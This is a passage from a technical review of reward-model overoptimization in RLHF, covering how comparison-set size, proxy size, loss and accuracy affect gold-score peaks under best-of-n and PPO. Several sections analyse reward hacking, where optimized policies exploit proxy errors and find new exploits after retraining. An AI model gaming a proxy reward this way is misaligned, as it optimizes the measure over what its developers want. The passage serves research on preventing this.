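Gao and colleagues trained 12-million-parameter proxies on different numbers of comparisons and optimized the policy against each one with best-of-n and PPO. For best-of-n, they also tested every combination of proxy size and dataset size. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, except among the smallest datasets, where proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Above that size, larger proxies generally improved faster with more data.

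Alpha and beta changed less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size, and the team offered no formula for either. Some of the irregularity may come from how they plotted the best-of-n coefficients, with each point averaged over all proxy sizes. Proxies of different sizes learn from extra data at different rates, so the average mixes several curves. Averaged coefficients also don't give the average peak height. For example, suppose two proxies have α = 1, but one has β = 0.1 and the other has β = 0.3. Their best-of-n peak heights are 2.5 and 0.83, which average 1.67, but the average β of 0.2 gives a height of only 1.25.

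Coste and colleagues also got better final gold scores with larger training sets, using 44-million-parameter proxies and flipping a quarter of the labels. They measured the score after a fixed amount of optimization (n = 12,500 for best-of-n, 3,000 steps for PPO), so the improvement could come from a higher peak, a slower fall after it, or both.

An experiment by Wolf and colleagues comes closer to isolating the amount of data. In the fourth round of retraining, they trained one variant of the reward model on all the comparisons from the four rounds and another on a sample of those comparisons the size of a single round. The full set was four times as large but no fresher, and it led to higher gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The first-round proxies, which had neither more data nor fresher data, did far worse, and the gold score fell below its starting value beyond about 200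 nats.

None of these experiments shows how the benefit of additional comparisons changes as the dataset grows. Stiennon and colleagues found an early hint when they trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, so accuracy grew roughly logarithmically. But accuracy on ordinary pairs of responses is only loosely related to how well a reward model holds up under optimization.

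### A ceiling on what M comparisons can achieve

Aouad and colleagues asked what is the most that M comparisons could add to the gold score, whatever reward model a developer trained on them. Their model omits language. It has a large set of possible responses, each with a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each response is suitable with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the scores.

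The initial policy chooses among the suitable responses without knowing their scores, so its average gold score is μ. The optimized policy chooses after seeing the comparisons, and its KL distance from the initial policy is at most K nats on average. Its gain over μ then obeys

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) sets the ceiling. If K is smaller, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use everything in the data. If log(1 + 2pM) is smaller, only more comparisons can raise the ceiling, however far the policy moves.

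The limit from K is σ·√(2K), the bound given earlier on any policy's gain. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing another gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than to pick the best suitable response in the comparisons, or an average one if they are all bad.

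If scores are normally distributed, the best of N responses is likely to score near √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean. The chance that one response scores more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as exp(−x²/2), and the best of N is likely to lie near the x where N·exp(−x²/2) = 1. The best score grows slowly because multiplying N by ten adds only a fixed amount to log N, and the square root slows the growth further.

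The exact proof uses the same idea. Let Z be the best response's lead over the mean, or zero if no response beats the mean. For any positive number t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the suitable responses in the comparisons, where R is a response's gold score. Each term in the sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

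average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals the ceiling.

If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), the ceiling is about 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by 37%. Doubling the 3.8σ ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons.

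The paper also gives a case that comes fairly close to the ceiling. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses up the M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking, so the policy can pick the best suitable response. The table below compares this case with the ceiling for p = 1 and unlimited K.

| Comparisons | Ceiling on the gain | KL distance at which data becomes the limit (nats) | Responses in a full ranking | Gain from the full ranking |
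|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77σ | 7.1 | 34 | 2.09σ |
| 4,800 | 4.28σ | 9.2 | 97 | 2.50σ |
| 38,400 | 4.74σ | 11.2 | 277 | 2.85σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 13.3 | 774 | 3.17σ |

For very large datasets the ceiling is at most √2 times the gain from a full ranking, so both grow as √log M. Part of the remaining gap comes from requiring the developer to fix the pairs in advance. A knockout tournament among 300,001 responses would also take 300,000 comparisons, and it would find the best response, about 4.6σ above the mean. But the pairings in each round depend on earlier results, so the developer couldn't fix them in advance.

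Noisy labels don't change the ceiling. They make the ranking harder to recover, but ordering the responses by their share of wins provably works almost as well when there are enough labels. The number needed depends on how noisy the labels are.

### How far to optimize

Based on the theorem, Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget, the largest KL distance a developer allows the policy to reach, grow with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

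Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify 2.3 more nats of KL distance. For best-of-n, KL distance is close to log n − 1, so 2.3 more nats means ten times as many samples per prompt. The number of samples per prompt should therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The formulas for the gold-score curve give the rule some support. The height of the best-of-n peak is α/2 times its distance d. If α stays constant as the dataset grows, and the height grows as √log M, then d must also grow as √log M, and the KL distance at the peak, d², grows as log M. β would fall as 1/√log M, or by about 29% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. But α probably rises with data, as it should with proxy size, and the peak would then move out more slowly.

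The rule is much less useful for choosing the budget. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the ceiling stops depending on K at 13.3 nats, but the full ranking of 774 responses gives no further improvement after 6.7 nats. These correspond to best-of-n with about 1.6 million and 2,100 samples, respectively. The budget also depends on p, which represents how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others and which nobody has measured. If p were 0.001, the data limit for 300,000 comparisons would drop from 13.3 nats to 6.4.

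The numbers are even less informative for reinforcement learning, because PPO moves much farther in KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement. With p = 1, the roughly 4,000 comparisons that Wolf and colleagues had pooled by their fourth round correspond to about 9 nats, yet their PPO policies still had gold scores above the starting value at more than 200 nats. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the gain at a given KL distance but doesn't require the gold score to fall at larger distances.

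### The experiment behind the law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 user prompts from Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. About a third concerned coding. For each prompt, they generated 600 responses with a 4-billion-parameter policy and split them into 300 pairs, using each response once. The gold reward model labeled all 300,000 pairs.

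The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The larger ones had more prompts, always with 300 pairs per prompt. Each proxy reward model was trained on its comparisons once, so the proxies with more data also had more training steps.

For the test, the policy generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The team ran best-of-n on these for values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached. They fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the peaks of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data, trying four choices of f. R² is the share of the variation in peak height that the curve accounts for.

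| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noise-free | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
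| 4B | Noise-free | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With noise-free labels, √log M also fitted the 1.7B proxies under both methods (R² = 0.989) and the 4B proxies under best-of-n (R² = 0.972).

For the noisy runs, the team drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The fits kept their shape but became slightly looser. The team suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons, so the law should hold more closely for larger datasets.

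Exponential tilting is a stand-in for reinforcement learning. It gives every response a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score, rather than keeping only the response with the highest score. With unlimited samples, this gives exactly the policy that maximizes the average proxy score minus a KL penalty. The team applied it to the same 8,192 responses per prompt, so they never trained a policy. PPO can produce responses that the initial policy would almost never write, and a fixed pool contains hardly any of those. The experiment also used no human labels, and the team lists both human preferences and policy training as future work.

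### Square root of the logarithm, or just the logarithm?

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't settle whether the peak grows as √log M or as log M. At 0.6B the two curves fit equally well, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, however, statistical tests favored √log M (p < 0.05 after correction for multiple tests).

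Growth in √log M and growth in log M are hard to tell apart here because log M only doubles over the experiment, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root is nearly a straight line over a range that short. If the ten peaks had followed √log M exactly, a straight line in log M would still have fitted them with an R² of 0.998.

For planning, √log M and log M give fairly similar predictions. Suppose both curves pass through the same peaks at 600 and 300,000 comparisons. At 30 million comparisons, √log M predicts a further gain equal to 59% of the rise between those two peaks, and log M predicts 74%. √M would predict a further gain of more than nine times that rise. The team didn't test a curve that levels off completely, or a very small power of M, and either could look much the same between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

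The theory is compatible with both versions, because √log M follows from assuming that gold scores are normally distributed. If the upper tail instead fell off exponentially, very good responses would be more common, and the best score among N responses would grow as log N. The team checked the gold scores for four of the test prompts. None of the distributions were quite normal, and all four were skewed towards low scores, which suggests that the upper tail is, if anything, shorter than a normal distribution's. That would favor √log M or something slower.

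A bigger worry is that the experiment may have missed some peaks. The largest n was 8,192, or about 8 nats. If a proxy's gold score was still rising there, its recorded peak is too low. Proxies trained on the most data should peak latest, so a cut-off would affect them most and make the returns to data look smaller than they are. The paper fits the peak heights but doesn't list the n at which each proxy peaked.

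Even a small error of this kind could change whether √log M or log M fits better. If the two curves agree at both ends of the range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the rise between them. Under the best-of-n formula, a proxy that peaks at 11 nats has reached 98% of its peak height at n = 8,192, and one that peaks at 16 nats has reached 91%, so a measurement there would miss 2% of the first peak and 9% of the second.

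The theorem gives a reason to suspect a cut-off. At 8 nats, the limit from K is 4.0σ. With p = 1, the limit from M passes that value at about 1,500 comparisons, so more data would not have raised the ceiling. The limit from M would remain the tighter one up to 300,000 comparisons only if p were about 0.5% or less.

### Where the theory and the experiment part ways

In the theory, a comparison gives information only about the two responses in it. The experiment tested proxies on new prompts, using responses that had not appeared in any comparison. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain from more comparisons for those responses.

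The training pairs don't match the theory's favorable case either. A full ranking requires each response to appear in many comparisons, but in the experiment each appeared in only one. If scores are independent and pairs don't overlap, the labels show which response won each pair but not how the winners compare with one another, so every winner would have the same expected gold score, 0.56σ above the mean, whether the dataset held 600 comparisons or 300,000.

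The real proxies improved with data because a reward model takes the text as input and can generalize from it. It can learn from one pair that a correct program is better than a broken one and apply this to programs outside its training data. The theory represents this generalization by a fixed number p, so it doesn't model how generalization improves as the dataset grows, which is what the experiment measured.

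Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimization resembles picking the best of many draws from a normal distribution using noisy comparisons. The good fits are weak evidence for this, because the curves have a free intercept and slope, and many other processes also have roughly logarithmic returns. It is safer to treat √log M as a curve that fits well between 600 and 300,000 comparisons than as a consequence of the theorem.

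### Why the theory has a ceiling but no fall

Overoptimization doesn't occur with the theory's proxy reward model, which scores each response by its posterior mean, the expected gold score given all the comparisons. Any policy that chooses responses based on the prompt and the comparisons has an average gold score equal to its average proxy score, so the gold score can't fall while the proxy score rises.

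Picking the response with the highest posterior mean does not, on average, inflate its estimated quality. Suppose 100 responses have true qualities with a variance of 1, and a developer measures each with independent noise that also has a variance of 1. The highest measurement averages 3.55, but that response's true quality averages only 1.77. This inflation is called the optimizer's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to Smith and Winkler in 2006. The posterior mean halves every measurement here, so the winner's score averages 1.77, the same as its true quality. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) cites the statistician Dawid for the general principle that a posterior distribution is the same whether one chose the quantity to estimate before or after looking at the data.

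With such a proxy, the gold score levels off when the data runs out, so exceeding the KL budget would waste computation but do no harm. The team's warning that a larger budget risks overoptimization must therefore come from experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, where optimizing against real proxies did lower the gold score.

A theory that includes the fall has to allow the proxy to be wrong in ways that optimization can find. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the proxy as given and measure its error ε as the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on the initial policy's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

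C/n + ε·√n

where C is smaller if the initial policy already produces good responses fairly often. The C/n term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The ε·√n term grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the proxy badly overrates. The two balance when n is proportional to ε^(−2/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss really does grow as ε·√n, and in tests on school math problems they saw the accuracy of best-of-n rise and then fall.

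A reward model's rare mistakes can do a lot of harm even if its average error is tiny. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless, but the proxy overrates it by five points and ranks it above all the others. Such responses add only 0.0025 to the mean squared error. Best-of-n picks one of them 1% of the time at n = 100, 63% of the time at n = 10,000, and almost always at n = 100,000. If more comparisons made these responses ten times rarer, the harm would start at an n ten times as large, which adds about 2.3 nats of KL divergence.

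This suggests another reason for the KL budget to grow with the logarithm of the dataset. If ε shrinks as 1/√M, a common rate in statistics, the best n grows as the cube root of M. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify raising the budget by about 0.8 nats, a third of the increase allowed by the rule from Aouad and colleagues. The bounds from Huang and colleagues cover the worst case, so a larger budget may be safe with real proxies, but a developer who wants to avoid the fall has reason to raise the budget more slowly than log M.

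Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a similar selection problem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under their conditions, a highly capable agent whose proxy contains too little information about the true reward does worse than an uninformed policy.

More data can delay the fall without removing it, even if developers aim the data at known weaknesses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers collected the exploits that a policy had found during training, built training data to correct them, and retrained the reward model. When they optimized a policy against the new reward model, the policy's scores on a separate evaluation, MindEval, again rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Most of the exploits in the second run were new.

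## How few comparisons are too few

A reward model may learn almost nothing from a very small dataset. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a validation loss barely below 0.693, the loss from guessing. Optimizing against these proxies hardly raised the gold score, even when picking the best of 1,000 responses.

Above 2,000 comparisons, larger proxies generally improved faster, but they did not start improving substantially earlier than small ones. This is odd if larger pretrained models have better features, because they should then need fewer examples. In a footnote to the preprint, Gao and colleagues warn that the result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup. The version published in 2023 keeps the warning about a possible artifact but omits the internal findings.

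### Too little data or too little training?

A proxy trained on fewer comparisons also gets fewer weight updates. The reward models were trained in batches of 64, so one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave only about 31 updates. That might be too few to train the layer that outputs the score, which has to be learned from scratch.

To test this, Gao and colleagues trained some proxies for four passes over 2,000 comparisons and others for one pass over 8,000. Each proxy got about 125 updates. The losses below are averages over proxies of different sizes.

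| Comparisons | Passes | Updates | Validation loss | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 31 | 0.6861 | 0.0070 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 125 | 0.6839 | 0.0093 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 125 | 0.6549 | 0.0383 |

Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one barely lowered the loss and did not change the gold score. With the same number of updates, one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved on random guessing about four times as much and gave a substantially higher gold score. A shortage of updates therefore can't explain the poor results at 2,000 comparisons. It probably can't explain them for smaller datasets either, since 500 comparisons repeated sixteen times contain less information than 2,000 repeated four times.

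The experiment doesn't show that 2,000 is the right number for other models, other kinds of response pairs or other training settings.

A toy calculation suggests why there might be a threshold. Suppose a pretrained model offers 1,000 features that have nothing to do with quality and one that picks the better response 55% of the time. With 500 comparisons, the best-scoring useless feature will match about 57% of the labels by chance, more than the useful feature is expected to match. With 2,000 comparisons, it will match only about 53.6%, which is less than the useful feature's 55%. Training on the same comparisons again doesn't remove these chance matches, which fits the result of the four-pass runs. A real reward model blends many features instead of choosing one, but chance matches cause errors in the same way.

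In this toy model, the useful feature overtakes the useless feature that does best by luck at about 1,050 comparisons. If the useful feature picked the better response 65% of the time, about 120 would be enough. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the useful feature's edge over chance, so better pretraining could lower it greatly.

Proxies could also be too small. The two near-chance proxies that the team left out of its fits had fewer than 3 million parameters. The paper plots their validation losses with those from the main size sweep, which used 90,000 comparisons, so a lack of data probably did not cause their poor performance. The smooth trends in alpha and beta therefore apply only to proxies with at least 3 million parameters, and extending the trends to smaller proxies would make those look better than they are.

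### What slightly better than chance is worth

If the reward model is equally confident about every pair and its confidence matches how often it is right, a loss of 0.6861 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%, and a loss of 0.6549 to about 64%. Choosing responses with a reward model that is 56% accurate improves them very little, even when the model has thousands to choose from.

If proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the proxy ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and the expected gain from best-of-n is ρ times the gain with a perfect proxy. The table gives these gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

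| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Gain at n = 10 | Gain at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 64% | 0.43 | 0.66 | 1.38 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.09 | 2.29 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.54 | 3.24 |

Picking the best of 1,000 responses with the 56% proxy improves quality by 0.61 standard deviations. A perfect judge gains almost as much (0.56) by picking the better of two. The proxy's correlation with quality is 0.19, so the noise in its score has about 27 times the variance of the part that tracks quality. The top-scoring response out of 1,000 therefore ranks first mostly because of a large positive error in its score.

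Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to anything the policy can exploit. Suppose instead that the proxy has learned only to score longer answers higher. Suppose also that quality rises by 0.19 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra length, up to two standard deviations above the average length, and falls by 0.4 for each additional one. Only about 2% of ordinary answers are longer than that, so the proxy's accuracy on ordinary pairs stays close to 56%. Best-of-10 still improves quality by about 0.25 standard deviations. But best-of-1,000 picks answers that average 3.24 standard deviations longer than usual, and their quality is about 0.11 standard deviations below the starting average. With a weak proxy of this kind, quality peaks early and at a low level.

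### Do modern pretrained models need fewer?

The experiment by Aouad and colleagues seems well suited to answering this, since their datasets start at 600 comparisons. But at 300 comparisons per prompt, the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The batch size was also 600, which means that a single pass was a single weight update. Prompts and updates then grew in step with the data:

| Comparisons | Prompts | Weight updates |
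|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 | 1 |
| 4,800 | 16 | 8 |
| 38,400 | 128 | 64 |
| 300,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

The learning rate was constant, with no warm-up, and the prompts were always added in the same order. A run on a small dataset is therefore the same as the start of a run on a larger one, if both start from the same weights. So the √log M curve could equally well describe how the peak height grows with training time.

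After one update, a proxy reward model may perform badly because it has seen only 600 comparisons, because they came from only two prompts, or because its weights have hardly changed. With the AdamW optimizer and the learning rate used here, the first update changes each weight by about 0.00001 at most. Running several passes over the 600 comparisons, as Gao and colleagues did with their 2,000, would show how much of the problem came from too little training. To measure the effect of too little variety, the 600 comparisons could be spread over 600 prompts.

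Even so, the fit gives some evidence against a sharp threshold at 2,000. The ten proxies were evenly spaced in √log M, so about three of them should have had 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If the peak height had stayed flat over those three and then risen linearly in √log M, the fit's R² would have been about 0.96. The actual R² was 0.992 for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies with noise-free labels, but about 0.97 for the 4-billion-parameter ones, which is too close to 0.96 to rule out a threshold.

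Tao, Du and Li (2025) give more direct evidence in *Limited Preference Data?*. They built reward models on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, using small samples of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, then scored the picks with a separate gold reward model. The average gold score was 0.68 with 100 comparisons. With 1,000, it was 1.49 when they trained the whole model and 1.43 when they trained only a small network on top of the frozen language model.

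Without the score of a randomly chosen response, we can't tell from the 0.68 whether 100 comparisons were better than none. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which trains reward models on batches of 50 comparisons, uses random choice as the zero point for this reason. But two reward models that picked at random would get about the same score, so the rise from 0.68 to more than 1.4 means that 1,000 comparisons, half of the 2022 threshold, very probably took the reward model well above chance.

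The base model mattered a lot. With 1,000 comparisons and full training, reward models built on two smaller language models (2 and 3 billion parameters) reached only 0.35 and 0.44, while four with 7 to 14 billion parameters reached between 1.24 and 1.49. This looks like the advantage of size that was missing in 2022, but the 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 8 billion. And if each base model generated its own candidate responses, some of the gap is due to worse responses, not less accurate reward models.

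A small network on a frozen model does so well, which suggests that the pretrained features already contain much of what the reward model needs. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) found the same with frozen features from Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. With few annotations, small reward models trained on these features did as well as or better than reward models fine-tuned from a language model, although they did worse on a dataset about helpfulness.

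Some methods work with even less data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a small classifier to predict preferences from a language model's internal activations, then uses it to label a larger dataset for training the policy. The policy's win rate against its starting point began to rise after about 100 training examples. With 500 examples, the method did as well as training the policy directly on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels.

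Small proxies can also be useful below the threshold. Wolf and colleagues' first-round proxies were trained on only about 1,000 comparisons, yet they kept the gold score above its starting value until about 200 nats.

The figure of 2,000 is therefore best read as specific to the 2022 setup. But the newer results don't establish that modern reward models need only 100 comparisons, because most of them come from light optimization, such as best-of-16, or from accuracy tests. *GFRIEND* (2025), for instance, reports that a reward model trained on about 3,000 examples sometimes matched models trained on full datasets on benchmarks. None of these results shows how a reward model trained on so few comparisons holds up at n = 10,000.

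### Getting more out of the same comparisons

Repeating the comparisons did not improve the proxies in 2022, but adding altered copies can help. Tao and colleagues trained a small network called a variational autoencoder on response embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent responses. They used it to generate slightly different embeddings and paired these as new comparisons, keeping the original labels. Starting from 1,000 real comparisons, enlarging the dataset fourfold in this way raised the gold score from 1.43 to 1.94, and enlarging it eightfold raised the score to 2.20. Starting from 100, enlarging it fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

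No human supplied new labels, so the original 1,000 comparisons must have contained information that ordinary training did not use. Adding random noise to the embeddings didn't work nearly as well, with a gold score of 1.32 at four times the data and 1.46 at eight times. The autoencoder probably helps because it keeps the altered embeddings close to those of real responses.

Another approach is to train the reward model first on preferences that are cheap to collect. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which models learned from millions of pairs taken from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that reverted suspected vandalism. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on small datasets covering summaries, common sense and ethics.

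With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly improved models above about 1 billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models still benefited, but less. Model size therefore mattered a good deal when data was scarce, at least once there was something relevant to transfer. This makes it more plausible that the uniform threshold found in 2022 came from the setup.

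Models also learned more from the forum pairs when they were trained to label each post "good" or "bad" than when they were trained to rank one post above another. Labeling gave about 5% higher accuracy with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2% with 5,000. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn the forum's order before it can learn a new one, while a good-or-bad judgment is less rigid. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, also found that forum preferences help most when fine-tuning data is scarce.

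Given such results, the number of comparisons is a poor measure of how much preference data a reward model has had. A model fine-tuned on 500 comparisons after millions of forum pairs was trained on far more preferences than a GPT-3 proxy with 2,000. The same is true of reward models built on a chat model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned on human preferences. To find out how few comparisons are enough on their own, researchers would have to start from base models without preference training, as Aouad and colleagues did, and vary the number of comparisons, prompts and updates separately.

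## Trading reward model size against data and ensembles

A larger reward model and a larger set of comparisons both raise the peak, so a developer with a limited budget has to choose between them. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of parameters and comparisons produced the loss. If so, a developer could choose the cheapest mix that reaches a given loss, and could rank reward models by validation loss without optimizing a policy against any of them.

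### Does equal loss mean equal robustness?

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with best-of-n by plotting the gold score at n = 1,000 against validation loss for proxies of different sizes trained on datasets of different sizes. If the hypothesis is right, the points should lie on one curve, with a small proxy trained on many comparisons close to a large proxy trained on few. Another plot shows the maximum gold score for each combination of proxy size and dataset size. The maximum is closer to what the hypothesis is about, but using it as a test would require comparing the maxima of combinations with equal losses, which the paper doesn't do.

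The team called its evidence weak without explaining why. One problem is that almost any set of proxies ranging from bad to good would show higher gold scores at lower loss, because proxies with a loss near 0.693 barely raise the gold score and good ones raise it a lot. The real test is whether proxies with the same loss but different sizes still get different gold scores. Most of the points are also averages over several training seeds, which hides part of the scatter.

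Comparing gold scores at a single value of n also can't distinguish a robust proxy from one that only starts well. For example, under the best-of-n formula, a hypothetical proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.20 and another with α = 0.8 and β = 0.118 both give a gold score of 1.25 at n = 1,000. By n = 60,000, the first has passed its peak and fallen to 1.16, while the second has risen to 1.35. A better test would plot α and β against validation loss to see whether changing the reward model's size and changing the amount of data produce the same curves.

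Another weakness of validation loss as a measure of robustness is that it depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect best-of-n selection. Suppose a proxy ranks 75% of pairs correctly and assigns 75% probability to its preferred response in each, for a loss of 0.56. Doubling all its scores raises that probability to 90% and the loss to 0.65, but best-of-n still picks the same responses. This matters less when all the proxies come from the same training recipe, as they did in 2022.

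The other weakness is that rare errors hardly affect the loss, even when they are bad enough to ruin best-of-n at large n. If the proxy scored one worthless response in 10,000 five points above the rest, the team's 10,000 held-out comparisons would include about two such responses, which together would add about 0.001 to the loss.

Coste and colleagues report the most direct evidence against the hypothesis in an appendix. They trained five proxies of 44 million parameters on the same noise-free comparisons, changing only the random seed. The validation losses differed slightly but did not predict which proxies would overoptimize under best-of-n. The proxy with the highest loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Proxies with the same size, the same data and nearly the same loss can therefore behave differently, so the hypothesis can only hold on average over many seeds.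 The differences in loss were too small to show whether a large gap would matter.

### Held-out accuracy under light and heavy optimization

Later work has mostly used accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that a reward model ranks correctly. Accuracy has the same limitation as validation loss. As Liu and colleagues point out, good predictions on the training distribution don't guarantee good results once the policy moves away from it. How much this matters depends on how hard the developer optimizes.

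When n is small, a reward model's accuracy predicts its best-of-n performance well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, in most of which the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They ran 113 reward models on it, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, including math, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87. However, best-of-16 moves only about 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the original policy, so this correlation is weak evidence about what happens near the peak.

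Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-n with PPO. They trained ten reward models on the same base model, flipping a different fraction of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold reward model for the other nine. For each pair, they measured the gain in gold score from optimizing the proxy, as a ratio of the gain from optimizing the gold score directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

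Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy on pairs of middling and poor responses best predicted the outcome for best-of-n, while accuracy on pairs of the best and middling responses best predicted it for PPO. The PPO result makes sense because a heavily optimized policy writes mostly high-scoring responses, so the proxy's mistakes among poor responses no longer matter. Validation loss on randomly chosen pairs gives no special weight to the best responses.

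The benchmark lost most of its predictive power when Malik and colleagues turned to PPO. They trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to roughly 60. The team reported the best checkpoint of each run, so the results would not show any differences in how much performance declined afterward.

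Several of the most accurate reward models did much worse than this. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu 3 family, and the mismatch hurt results even though both families descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than PPO used. Two reward models with the same accuracy or size are therefore not necessarily interchangeable.

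*R-Align* (2026) reports an even sharper difference between two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge. The models had 14 billion and 32 billion parameters and performed about equally well on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the policy trained with the smaller model kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the one trained with the larger model collapsed. Among the top reward models tested in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training.

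### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

This is partly because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy barely changes, even when the ranking is perfect. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold.

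To test this, they trained reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying how many of the comparisons used the policy's own responses. They also compressed the gaps between the gold reward model's scores while keeping the scores in the same order. The table shows some of these reward models, all on a common scale.

| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
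|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with score variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of reward models, since the compressed one was designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. For a time, training on one of the learned proxies worked better than training on the gold score itself.

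These results are about speed, though, while most of the size and data experiments compare gold scores at equal KL distance. Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score at a shorter KL distance. With longer training, the gold score under the learned proxies leveled off sooner and could fall. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Their work is a strong argument against choosing a reward model for a short training run by accuracy alone, but it doesn't refute a link between loss and the peak gold score.

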